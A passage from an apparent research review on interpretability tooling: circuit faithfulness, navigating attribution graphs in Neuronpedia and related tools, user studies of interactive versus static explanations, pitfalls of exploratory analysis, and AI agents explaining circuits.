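Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit that can be faithful. That limit may be too high, because they rank edges by size without testing their effects. Their method closely resembles the similarity-based ranking that did poorly in MIB, and a better ranking might need fewer edges. Setting edges to zero can also put the model in an unnatural state, which would make small circuits look less faithful than they are.

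*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* compares both kinds of test on GPT-2 Small. Its method trains an on-off switch for every attention block, MLP block, attention head and neuron, and replaces the activations of switched-off parts with those from a prompt that has a different answer. The paper covers the giving task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a sentence with a year later than the one given. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all tokens are from the full model's, and 0 means they match.

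| Task | Method | Heads kept, of 144 | Preference for the right answer (full model) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | Edge pruning | 41 | 3.21 (3.18) | 0.36 |
| Giving | Node pruning | 21 | 3.20 (3.18) | 0.60 |
| Pronouns | Edge attribution patching | 106 | 2.56 (2.62) | 0.15 |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 37 | 2.62 (2.62) | 0.49 |
| Years | Edge pruning | 74 | 0.39 (0.37) | 0.04 |
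| Years | Node pruning | 28 | 0.39 (0.37) | 0.01 |

The smaller circuits do as well as the larger ones or better when judged only on the right answer. But on two of the three tasks, they match the full model less closely than the larger ones do when all the other tokens are included. Explaining why the model prefers "Austin" to "Sacramento" can therefore take a smaller graph than also explaining why it gave 7.7% to "not".

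The right unit also varies from task to task within a model. The circuit for the pronoun task includes the last MLP but only 80 of its 3,072 hidden neurons, so drawing that MLP as a single box would greatly exaggerate how much of it matters. The circuit for the giving task keeps all twelve MLPs and about two-thirds of their hidden neurons.

Node pruning does not show which parts of the model exchange information. A set of "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" features could pass every test in the table above even if the arrows between them were wrong. Checking the arrows requires a test that cuts individual edges or paths.

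## Which levels of detail can a reader move between?

Tools for attribution graphs let a reader move from a diagram with a handful of boxes, through several intermediate levels, down to the passages of text on which a single feature is active. People call most of these moves "zooming", but the word covers three operations: enlarging the picture, changing a threshold, and opening or closing a group.

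### Three kinds of zoom

Two Neuronpedia controls help when nodes in a graph overlap, but neither adds a node or an edge. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced an "Expand" toggle for graphs with more than 16 tokens. It spreads the tokens out so that the nodes above them are easier to click, and Lin describes switching it off as zooming back out. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added buttons for zooming and panning the subgraph of pinned nodes (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*).

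Readers can change how much of a graph they see by moving a threshold on the page. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, a graph file can include each node's influence, which the page uses to hide or restore nodes. However, circuit-tracer normally prunes the graph before it writes this file, and the example code from Hanna and colleagues uses thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. Setting the page's threshold to its maximum therefore restores only what is in the file, which may be much less than the full graph. The file format has no influence value for edges, so the page's threshold works only on nodes. To recover an edge that circuit-tracer removed, the user has to generate the graph again with a higher edge threshold.

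A threshold also applies to the whole graph. A reader who adjusts it to see more detail about the "Texas" step also gets more detail about the rest of the graph, because nodes return in order of their influence on the output.

Opening a group shows the separate features inside one box and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. It doesn't change which features the diagram includes, so it doesn't affect the completeness or replacement score.

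In the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues published, hovering over a box displays its features, which can reveal differences that the label doesn't show. In their addition diagram, for example, some features in the same box respond to a number's approximate size more precisely than others. But the arrows still connect whole boxes, so the reader can't see which feature receives an input and which one passes it on.

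In circuit-tracer, users can ungroup the features so that each pinned feature has its own arrows. This is the better way to check for a path that exists only because the features were merged. However, ungrouping removes the box, and to restore it the user has to select its members one by one or load a saved version.

### Where the design comes from

In 1996, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave this advice for exploring data: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. Interfaces for attribution graphs follow it closely. The reader sees the pruned graph, filters it, and clicks on a node for its details. Ameisen and colleagues wanted their interface to help people trace paths, return to nodes they have already visited, and see the evidence about a feature only when they need it.

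Expandable groups also came before attribution graphs. In 2017, Kanit Wongsuphasawat and colleagues described a visualizer for TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. It drew a network as nested boxes, and clicking on a box opened it in place while its surroundings stayed visible. This worked because programmers had already arranged the operations into named groups in their code. The features in an attribution graph don't come grouped, so a person or a program has to group them first.

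*Summit*, which Fred Hohman and colleagues published in 2019, used the name "attribution graph" for diagrams of image classifiers. Readers could move from a graph of the network to example images for each part. Each graph combined data from many images of the same class, so it showed what the network typically used to recognize that class. A graph for a single prompt is easier to test but shows less about how the model behaves in general.

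### From text examples to a sentence

The levels in today's tools run roughly as follows, from the most detailed to the least:

| Level | What the reader sees | What is out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples | Passages on which one feature is active | The feature's role on this prompt |
| Feature label | A few words about the feature | Passages that don't fit the label |
| Single node | Its largest inputs and outputs | Longer paths |
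| Pruned graph | Often hundreds of nodes | Weak nodes and edges |
| Pinned subgraph | The nodes a user has selected | All other nodes |
| Supernode diagram | A few labelled boxes | Differences within each box |
| Written summary | A sentence or a chain of words | The sizes of effects, and often whole branches |

The step from text examples to a label is easy to overlook because Neuronpedia writes the labels automatically. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a method that makes these labels much shorter, in one case reducing 23 words to "sounds". The method also gives a language model the tokens that a feature promotes, which made some labels more accurate. An older method had described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, but the new method labelled it "cities" because the promoted tokens were all cities.

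At launch, Neuronpedia used the new labels for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 (2B). Lin warns that the labels may miss subtle patterns in longer passages, although no example had turned up. Readers see the label when they hover over a node, before looking at any passages, so a misleading label can make them skip an important node.

### Exploring the Dallas graph in Neuronpedia

Hanna and colleagues provide a ready-made graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 (2B), built with per-layer transcoders. A reader could explore it like this, using the controls that Hanna and colleagues and Neuronpedia document:

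1. Choose the graph from the "Select Graph" menu. The pruned graph appears above the words of the prompt. It opens at a node threshold of 0.6, so many of the weaker nodes are already hidden.
2. Adjust the filter. A higher threshold brings back weaker nodes all over the graph, and a lower one removes more.
3. Click on the output "Austin". The connections panel lists the nodes with the largest direct effects on it. A node that acts only through others doesn't appear until the reader clicks further back.
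4. Click on one of those features. Another panel shows the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. "Edit" lets the reader replace its label.
5. Hold Ctrl or Cmd and click to pin the feature. It appears in the subgraph with arrows to and from the other pinned nodes. Its connections to nodes outside the selection don't appear there.
6. Hold G and click on several pinned features to group them, then click on the label below the group to name it "Texas". The subgraph becomes easier to read, but the separate arrows of the features disappear.
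7. Read the completeness and replacement scores below the subgraph.
8. Click "Steer" to change the activity of a feature or group in the model and see what it answers.

Lin demonstrated the last step on this prompt. When Lin suppressed the "capital" group, the model output "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group produced "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also steer with a feature that isn't in the graph. When Lin searched for a California feature and added it, the model output "Sacramento".

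Lin calls the results of suppressing the two groups "pretty strong evidence" for the proposed circuit, which the post summarizes as a chain from Dallas to Texas to capital to Austin. The results are good evidence that both groups matter, but they fit two separate branches that meet at "say Austin", as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, better than they fit this chain. If "capital" depended on "Texas", suppressing "Texas" should also have weakened the model's tendency to name a capital, but the model still named one, Albany. The one-line summary turns the two branches into a single chain, and someone who read only the summary could not tell.

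A reader who doubts the diagram can return to the individual features. Hanna and colleagues explain that a graph's web address stores its pinned nodes and groups, so anyone with the link can open the same selection, ungroup "Texas" and read the passages that activate each feature. Neuronpedia's "Remix" button generates a new graph from an edited prompt. For Gemma 2 (2B), it also lets users switch from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders, which makes it easier to check whether a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" appears with only one kind of transcoder.

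### Moving from heads to features

Attention heads need different views because a head connects pairs of tokens and may do so for different reasons in different texts. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets users look at one head or zoom out to a "global" view of many heads. Zooming out adds data about other heads instead of summarizing the one on the screen.

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, has more levels. It starts with a scatter plot in which each point is an attention head, and the user chooses what the axes measure. The user can select a head to see passages of text, and hover over a token to see which earlier tokens the head attends to. For each of these pairs of tokens, the tool can list the features that explain the attention and the features that determine what the head copies.

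An example from a poem shows why the lowest level of detail matters. A head attended from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The tokens alone don't explain this, because the head seemed to match repeated text and "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The features showed that the head was matching the vowel sound at the end of a line.

In a harder case, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had activated a feature for Zambia on "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A reader could not have found this from the passage alone, because the word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia.

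HeadVis also has limits at its lowest level. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they couldn't see any rule that depends on competition between tokens, such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". The tool also plots a head's activity in a few dimensions, where separate clusters can suggest that the head has several functions. The researchers use these plots only as a source of hypotheses, because the plots can leave out differences that matter or show differences that don't affect attention.

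In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) brought the tool to Neuronpedia, where it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A "Finder" ranks a model's heads by measures such as how strongly they repeat earlier patterns. Anthropic's public code doesn't let users type in new text or rank all the heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, though the researchers used both functions. They used the second to find the head that had put the Zambia feature on "a". The code is a reference version that Luger and colleagues don't maintain.

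### When changing the level means starting again

In some tools, a reader can't move between levels without repeating the analysis. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library of 13 methods for finding circuits. Before the search begins, the user chooses between whole components, such as attention heads, and individual neurons. The search scores every unit at that level, so the user should be able to try a different cut-off without searching again. Going from components to neurons takes a new search, and some methods can't do both. ACDC, for example, works only on whole components.

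If one search selects an MLP and a separate search selects neurons, the neurons may come from a part of the model that the first search left out. A reader therefore can't always expand a component in the coarser result to find the neurons in the finer one.

Franco and colleagues' ACC++ graphs also have a fixed level of detail, although each edge has a written description. On the Dallas prompt, one path runs from "state" to "containing" and then to "Dallas", where it adds a signal described as "predictable continuations". The user can adjust how far a head's attention has to fall before the method stops removing signals. A lower threshold removes more signals and generally gives a larger graph, but changing the threshold requires tracing the circuit again.

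The descriptions are convenient for reading along a path but less reliable than feature labels. When a language model judged which passages fitted a description, its median accuracy was 60% for Gemma 2 (2B), compared with 76% for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier study. Readers should therefore check the passages behind a description before relying on it.

### Signs of what is missing

Neuronpedia gives readers the most direct information about what is lost as they explore an attribution graph, because it shows completeness and replacement scores for both the whole graph and the subgraph of nodes they have pinned. Comparing the subgraph's scores before and after pinning a node shows how much that node contributes. Neuronpedia's announcement doesn't specify whether the scores update immediately.

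The scores may also miss some of the loss from pruning. The file format doesn't record how many nodes and edges circuit-tracer removed before writing the file. If the page calculates the scores from the edges in the file, it leaves out the inputs that were already removed, and the scores will be too high. Comparing them with scores for the full graph in circuit-tracer would show whether this happens.

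Unlike other graphs, those with attention features can keep some information about hidden nodes. When pruning removes a feature that helped determine where a head attended, the file can keep the feature's name in a separate list. The connections panel can still show the feature as a contributor, although the main graph omits it. These graphs arrived in April 2026, the same month that Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* gives for the circuit tracer's latest update.

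CircuitKIT has a broader set of checks, running six diagnostics of a circuit with one command, partly because a single faithfulness score can be misleading. Seth and colleagues point out that changing the values that replace the ablated activations can reverse the ranking of two methods. But these checks need further runs of the model, so they are more useful for evaluating a finished circuit than for guiding each click. HeadVis has many measures of what a head does, but none that Luger and colleagues describe shows how much of the head's behaviour the visible examples cover.

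A score for the whole graph also can't show where inputs are hidden. It would be more useful to add two arrows into each node, one for its hidden positive inputs and one for its hidden negative inputs. In the invented example where pruning removed the "state" feature, the reader would see 3 from "Dallas" and, if the error node was hidden too, +1.5 and −0.5 from hidden inputs. The inputs would again add up to the activation of 4, and the reader would know which node to open next.

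## Does exploring a graph teach more than reading a summary?

No published study appears to have compared what some people learn from exploring an attribution graph with what others learn from a static diagram or summary of the same graph. Experiments on other kinds of explanation suggest that exploring sometimes helps, depending on the subject and on how much guidance people get. They also suggest that people judge their own understanding badly.

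The case studies by Lindsey and colleagues show that experts can find mechanisms by exploring graphs with a tool their own team built, but the studies don't show what those experts, or anyone else, would have learned from a good summary.

### Four ways to measure understanding

The simplest test is to ask people what the model will output on a new prompt. This works badly for prompts like the Dallas one, because anyone who knows that Sacramento is the capital of California can guess the model's answer about Oakland without looking at a graph. The test would be more useful on prompts where the model makes mistakes, because knowing the right answer wouldn't be enough to predict the output.

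Asking people to predict the effect of an intervention is closer to what a graph is for. Someone who had read only Lin's one-line summary of the Dallas graph, which describes a single chain, might expect the model to stop naming capitals when the Texas features are turned off. A reader who had noticed the graph's two separate branches would be more likely to predict the real result, which is that the model names the capital of another state.

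Researchers could also plant an error in a diagram and count how many people find it. For example, they could put a feature that makes "Austin" less likely into the "say Austin" group. People with only a summary would have almost no chance of finding it, since they couldn't look at the feature. The test therefore suits people who need to check explanations, but it is a poor measure of who learned more from a correct one.

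Finally, researchers can ask people how well they feel they understand. This feeling is easy to measure, and it matters because people who feel sure may stop checking, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

A fair experiment would also give both groups the same amount of time, including the time people exploring a graph need to learn the interface. Leaving out that learning time could make exploration look better than it is.

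### The closest study

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application that includes circuit graphs. ELIA has three pages, each with a different kind of analysis of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On the circuit page, users can view the whole graph, a small part of it, or a single feature. A second AI model writes an explanation for each picture. Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour using all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

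Novices averaged 95% on the questions, students with some experience of language models 98%, and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that ELIA made the analyses accessible to beginners. But the questions were too easy to reveal much of a gap, and there was no comparison group. The students could have found the answers in the written explanations without learning anything from the graph.

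In the interviews, students often felt overwhelmed by the main circuit graph, but they consistently praised the view that shows a small part of it. They also relied on the person running the session for context, so they might have done worse alone.

The paper reports a clear preference for interactive displays over static ones, but it compares pages about different things. It also counts the heatmap as static, though elsewhere it describes the heatmap as interactive. None of the students saw a static version of the circuit graph.

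ELIA's graphs are also much cruder than the ones on Neuronpedia. Its transcoder has 512 features per layer, whereas one with the usual ratio of features to residual stream dimensions would have over 100,000. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the labels include "country-related terms" and "country-related phrases", which hardly explain how the model produces "Paris".

### Interactive and static explanations of other things

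The best result for interaction comes from a tool that teaches how language models work in general. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) lets people type text into GPT-2, open up its components, and change the settings that control how it picks the next word. The researchers split 90 people who knew little about generative AI into three equal groups, which spent up to 45 minutes either using the tool, reading a blog post or watching a video. The tool group scored 73.3% on a closed-book, seven-question quiz, significantly higher than either other group (p = 0.021 for both comparisons).

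Interaction may not account for all of the benefit, because the three formats also differed in their pictures, wording and order. Users rated a step-by-step guide the most helpful feature, and a static page could have one too. The researchers had added the guide because some users of an earlier version didn't know where to look first. Someone opening an attribution graph has the same problem, with many more things to look at, so a graph without a guide might do worse than this tool did.

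Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, made a cleaner comparison. They assigned each of 605 people to one of four topics, such as fairness or language models. Some got an interactive article, some got a PDF of it without the interactive parts, and some got nothing. Everyone answered questions about their topic before and after.

After adjusting for earlier scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group (p = 0.64), and people who got neither scored 0.04 lower (p = 0.13). The paper still calls the interactive articles effective, mainly because that group's scores rose. But scores rose in the other groups too, so the comparison between groups is better evidence. On questions about topics people hadn't been assigned, the interactive group did significantly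 better than people who got neither, but not significantly better than the PDF group.

The test had only a few questions per topic, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The result for language models is still discouraging, because scores on that topic fell somewhat in all three groups. Its interactive article let people hide a word in a sentence and see how the model's predictions changed with the surrounding words, but this kind of interaction doesn't seem to be enough by itself to teach the topic.

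*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) used a test closer to the kind needed for attribution graphs. Non-experts tried to predict a machine learning model's output. Those who chose questions about the model from a fixed set predicted significantly better than those who received a static explanation. People who understood the model better had also asked more questions, though they may simply have been more motivated. Choosing from a list of sensible questions is also much easier than deciding which of several hundred nodes to click on.

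In a smaller study, *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people spent about 90 minutes each with explanations of a model that identifies birds. Interactive controls helped them find what they wanted and investigate the model beyond the immediate task, but some controls overwhelmed them. These explanations concerned images of birds, which have a familiar form that the features in an attribution graph lack.

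### Letting beginners change the model

Neuronpedia's graphs also let readers intervene on the model, which none of these studies tested. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave that ability to beginners. It shows a grid with a row for each token in the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word closest to the model's internal state at that point. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, which copies the internal state across. In the paper's example, copying a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

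The researchers recruited people with no formal background in AI and assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. The comparison provides some evidence about whether changing a model's internal states teaches more than changing its input and settings. Because both tools are interactive, it doesn't show whether interaction teaches more than a static page.

On a 13-question test, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. PatchLens therefore had little or no advantage on this test, and it may have been considerably worse. One question depended on the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 questions out of 12.

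The questions were about language models in general, such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers. None tested whether people could predict the result of an intervention, a skill PatchLens might be expected to teach.

The clearest difference between the groups was in what people did. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Part of this difference comes from the design of PatchLens, which shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. The prompts also tended to copy the form of the tutorial's examples. For instance, one participant adapted the tutorial's prompt beginning "Earlier I told you my favorite color" to be about pets. Readers might explore a graph viewer more if it came with a few good questions than if it only offered more controls.

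About a third of PatchLens users also mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. About 10% of PatchLens users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background, compared with 45% of Transformer Explainer users. Attribution graphs could easily cause both problems, because readers have to find their way around the graph and know what a feature or an error node is.

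Beginners may also not know how to interpret a result. If copying a state changes nothing, a researcher learns that the relevant information is probably somewhere else. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a learner can't tell whether that is the reason, or whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken. A beginner who suppressed a supernode on Neuronpedia and got the same answer would have the same problem.

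### Feeling sure

In the Transformer Explainer study, people who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but they scored lower on the quiz. *Transformer Explainer* suggests that this may be "illusory understanding", where a smooth story makes people feel they have understood it but doesn't help them remember it. A tidy diagram of the Dallas circuit could plausibly have the same effect, because it takes seconds to follow and gives no sign of the hundreds of nodes that its author left out.

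Exploring doesn't reliably keep people from overrating their understanding. PatchLens users, who had changed the model's internal states, rated their understanding at 3.45 out of 5 and answered 57% of the questions correctly. Transformer Explainer users rated theirs slightly lower, at 3.30, but answered 67% correctly. When the researchers put the ratings on the same scale as the scores, PatchLens users overrated themselves on six of nine learning objectives and Transformer Explainer users on one. The conversion is rough and most objectives had only one question, so the exact counts don't mean much, but PatchLens users were no more modest about what they knew than Transformer Explainer users.

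In Zhao and colleagues' study, people who read about language models in either format rated their general AI literacy higher afterwards, but their test scores didn't improve. In the dialogue study, the interactive groups made better predictions, but how well people felt they understood changed little. Asking users which format they prefer, or which one made things clear, is therefore a poor way to choose between a graph and a summary.

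Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students looked at a model's internal states. Some became less confident, and they were the ones who had been most confident at the start. One said, "I am now more aware of how confused I am". The researchers see this as a correction rather than a loss, because the same students were making competent observations. If they are right, a study that relied on self-ratings would count some of the learning as failure.

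### What exploring makes possible, and what it costs

The best argument for exploring a graph is that it lets readers check a claim. A summary of the Dallas graph might say that the model works out the state first and then the capital. Someone with the graph can look for an edge that skips Texas, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph they would find one. They can also open the "Texas" box to check whether merging features created the path through it, while readers of the summary have to trust that its author checked.

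Readers who explore the graph can also find features and paths that the author left out of the summary as boring, as long as those features and paths are still in the file. Readers with a different question may need them.

The most obvious drawback of exploring a graph is the time it takes. Someone can read a one-sentence summary in a few seconds, whereas annotating a whole graph by hand can take one to two hours. Few readers need to annotate a whole graph, but even checking one box means reading text examples for several features. A summary by a careful author is probably better for someone who only wants to know roughly what the model did.

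Interactive tools don't necessarily take more mental effort than reading. Users of Transformer Explainer reported less effort than readers of the blog post, and PatchLens users reported even less, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. The complaints about ELIA's main graph suggest that the number of items on the screen matters more than interactivity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. By that standard, readers can search a pruned graph with hundreds of nodes, but they still need a small diagram to reason with.

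### The freedom to find a good story

The same paper raises a more serious problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

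Someone exploring a graph also considers many explanations of how the model reached its answer, usually without counting them. If a reader considers 20 false explanations, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking convincing, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The reader will remember the explanation that looked convincing and may forget the other 19.

Interpretability methods make this easier because they can produce plausible results where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights. Exhaustive searches of toy models, including random networks, found many incompatible explanations that fitted the same behaviour.

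More data doesn't always settle which explanation is right. If a model has two routes to "Austin" and each is enough alone, a reader could give a convincing explanation based on either one. The paper calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to tell the explanations apart. Also, any text that mentions Dallas is likely to activate some features about Texas, so a reader who looks for Texas features on the Dallas prompt will probably find them whether or not the model used them to reach the answer.

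One protection is to run the same analysis on something that can't contain the mechanism, such as a model with scrambled weights. If the real model gives a stronger result than each of 20 scrambled versions, the probability that this happened by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. For attribution graphs this would take a lot of compute, because each scrambled model would need its own transcoder. The paper also lists controls that need less compute, such as shuffling labels, which Birardi and Paulo did with their groups of features.

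The paper explicitly exempts exploratory work from its framework, because exploring is meant to produce hypotheses. It is fine to browse a graph until something looks interesting, but it is a mistake to treat the result as already tested. A reader who finds a promising path can write down what should happen on a different prompt, or after a particular intervention, and then test that prediction.

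Reading a summary has the same problem, because its writer explored the graph first and was just as free to choose a pleasing explanation. Someone who reads only the summary can't see how many other explanations the writer considered, or try any of them.

### Can AI agents do the exploring?

AI agents could do much of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents explain circuits that someone else has already found. They used 84 small models trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so they knew the function of each of the 163 attention heads and MLPs in the circuits.

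In the HYVE system, an agent examines one component at a time. It writes code to observe what the component does, proposes an explanation, and designs an intervention to test it. If the result contradicts the explanation, the agent tries a different explanation. At the end, it assigns each component one of five roles, describes what the component does, and states what task the whole circuit performs.

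| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look because an agent that always chose the most common role, which applies to 72 of the 163 components, would be right 44% of the time. Qwen picked the correct role for two-thirds of the components but worked out only a quarter of the tasks. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best agents scored only about 0.6 on them.

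The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations. They more often went wrong later, when they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or ended without a settled answer. Much like people exploring a graph, agents therefore find it easier to come up with plausible explanations than to test them well. Newer models may well be better at testing them.

It is unclear how far these results apply to attribution graphs, because the circuits had an average of two components and a typical pruned graph has hundreds of nodes. Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These results are encouraging but cover only one circuit.

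Agents can also appear to understand a circuit because they have read about it. Khan and colleagues left two well-known circuits out of their benchmark for this reason. The Dallas graph would also be a bad test, since a recent model has probably seen several published explanations of it.

### From 1,000 graphs to two

Agents can also help people decide which graphs are worth exploring. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, after filtering out passages where the next word was too predictable or uninformative. Their software grouped the features, and GPT-5.4 then rated each graph on several measures of how interesting it was. The researchers looked at the 10 resulting graphs and found two interesting.

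In one, the passage ended with "the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma 2 (2B) continued with "Fork". Many river-related features were active, although the passage hadn't mentioned water. When the model kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a typical name for a branch of a river, so river features could help produce "Fork" without any plan for later words. One could help distinguish these explanations by suppressing the river features and checking whether the later words change more than "Fork" does.

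The other passage was about a film that won the Academy Award for Best something. The model's most likely next words were award categories, and the graph had separate groups for several of them, including animation and documentary. This suggests the model was promoting several answers at once.

Grouping the features for all 1,000 graphs would have cost roughly $50, which is very cheap for finding graphs worth a closer look. But we don't know how many of the graphs were interesting, because people reviewed only the 10 that passed the filter. Checking a random sample of the other 990 would let us estimate how many interesting graphs the filter missed. A model that rates graphs by how interesting they seem may also favour graphs that make a good story.

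### When a machine writes the summary

ELIA gives an AI model a picture of the circuit graph and a list of its most active features, and the model writes an explanation of the graph. The software then splits the explanation into separate claims and checks them. For the main circuit graph, 45 of 46 claims passed.

However, some of the checks were weak. The software compared numbers and feature names with the data, and asked the same AI model to judge the more general claims. One claim was that the early layers break down the basic elements of the text. The checker accepted it partly as a "well-established general principle". Such a claim would pass for almost any prompt, so the reader learns nothing from it about this particular graph.

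Franco and colleagues automated less of the job. To make the static figures in their paper, they inspected interactive versions of their graphs and selected the main signals and components. Claude helped by drawing a simplified view of the main paths, based on the traced graph and its automatically generated labels. Both Claude and the researchers therefore chose what to include, and readers can't tell from a figure which of them left out a given detail.

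But the researchers also published the interactive versions. For the Dallas prompt, a reader can hide weak edges, remove nodes that don't lead to the output, and see the 40 passages that score highest for the signal an edge carries. Most people will look only at the figure, but someone who doubts it can open the graph behind it and look for a path that Claude or the researchers dropped.
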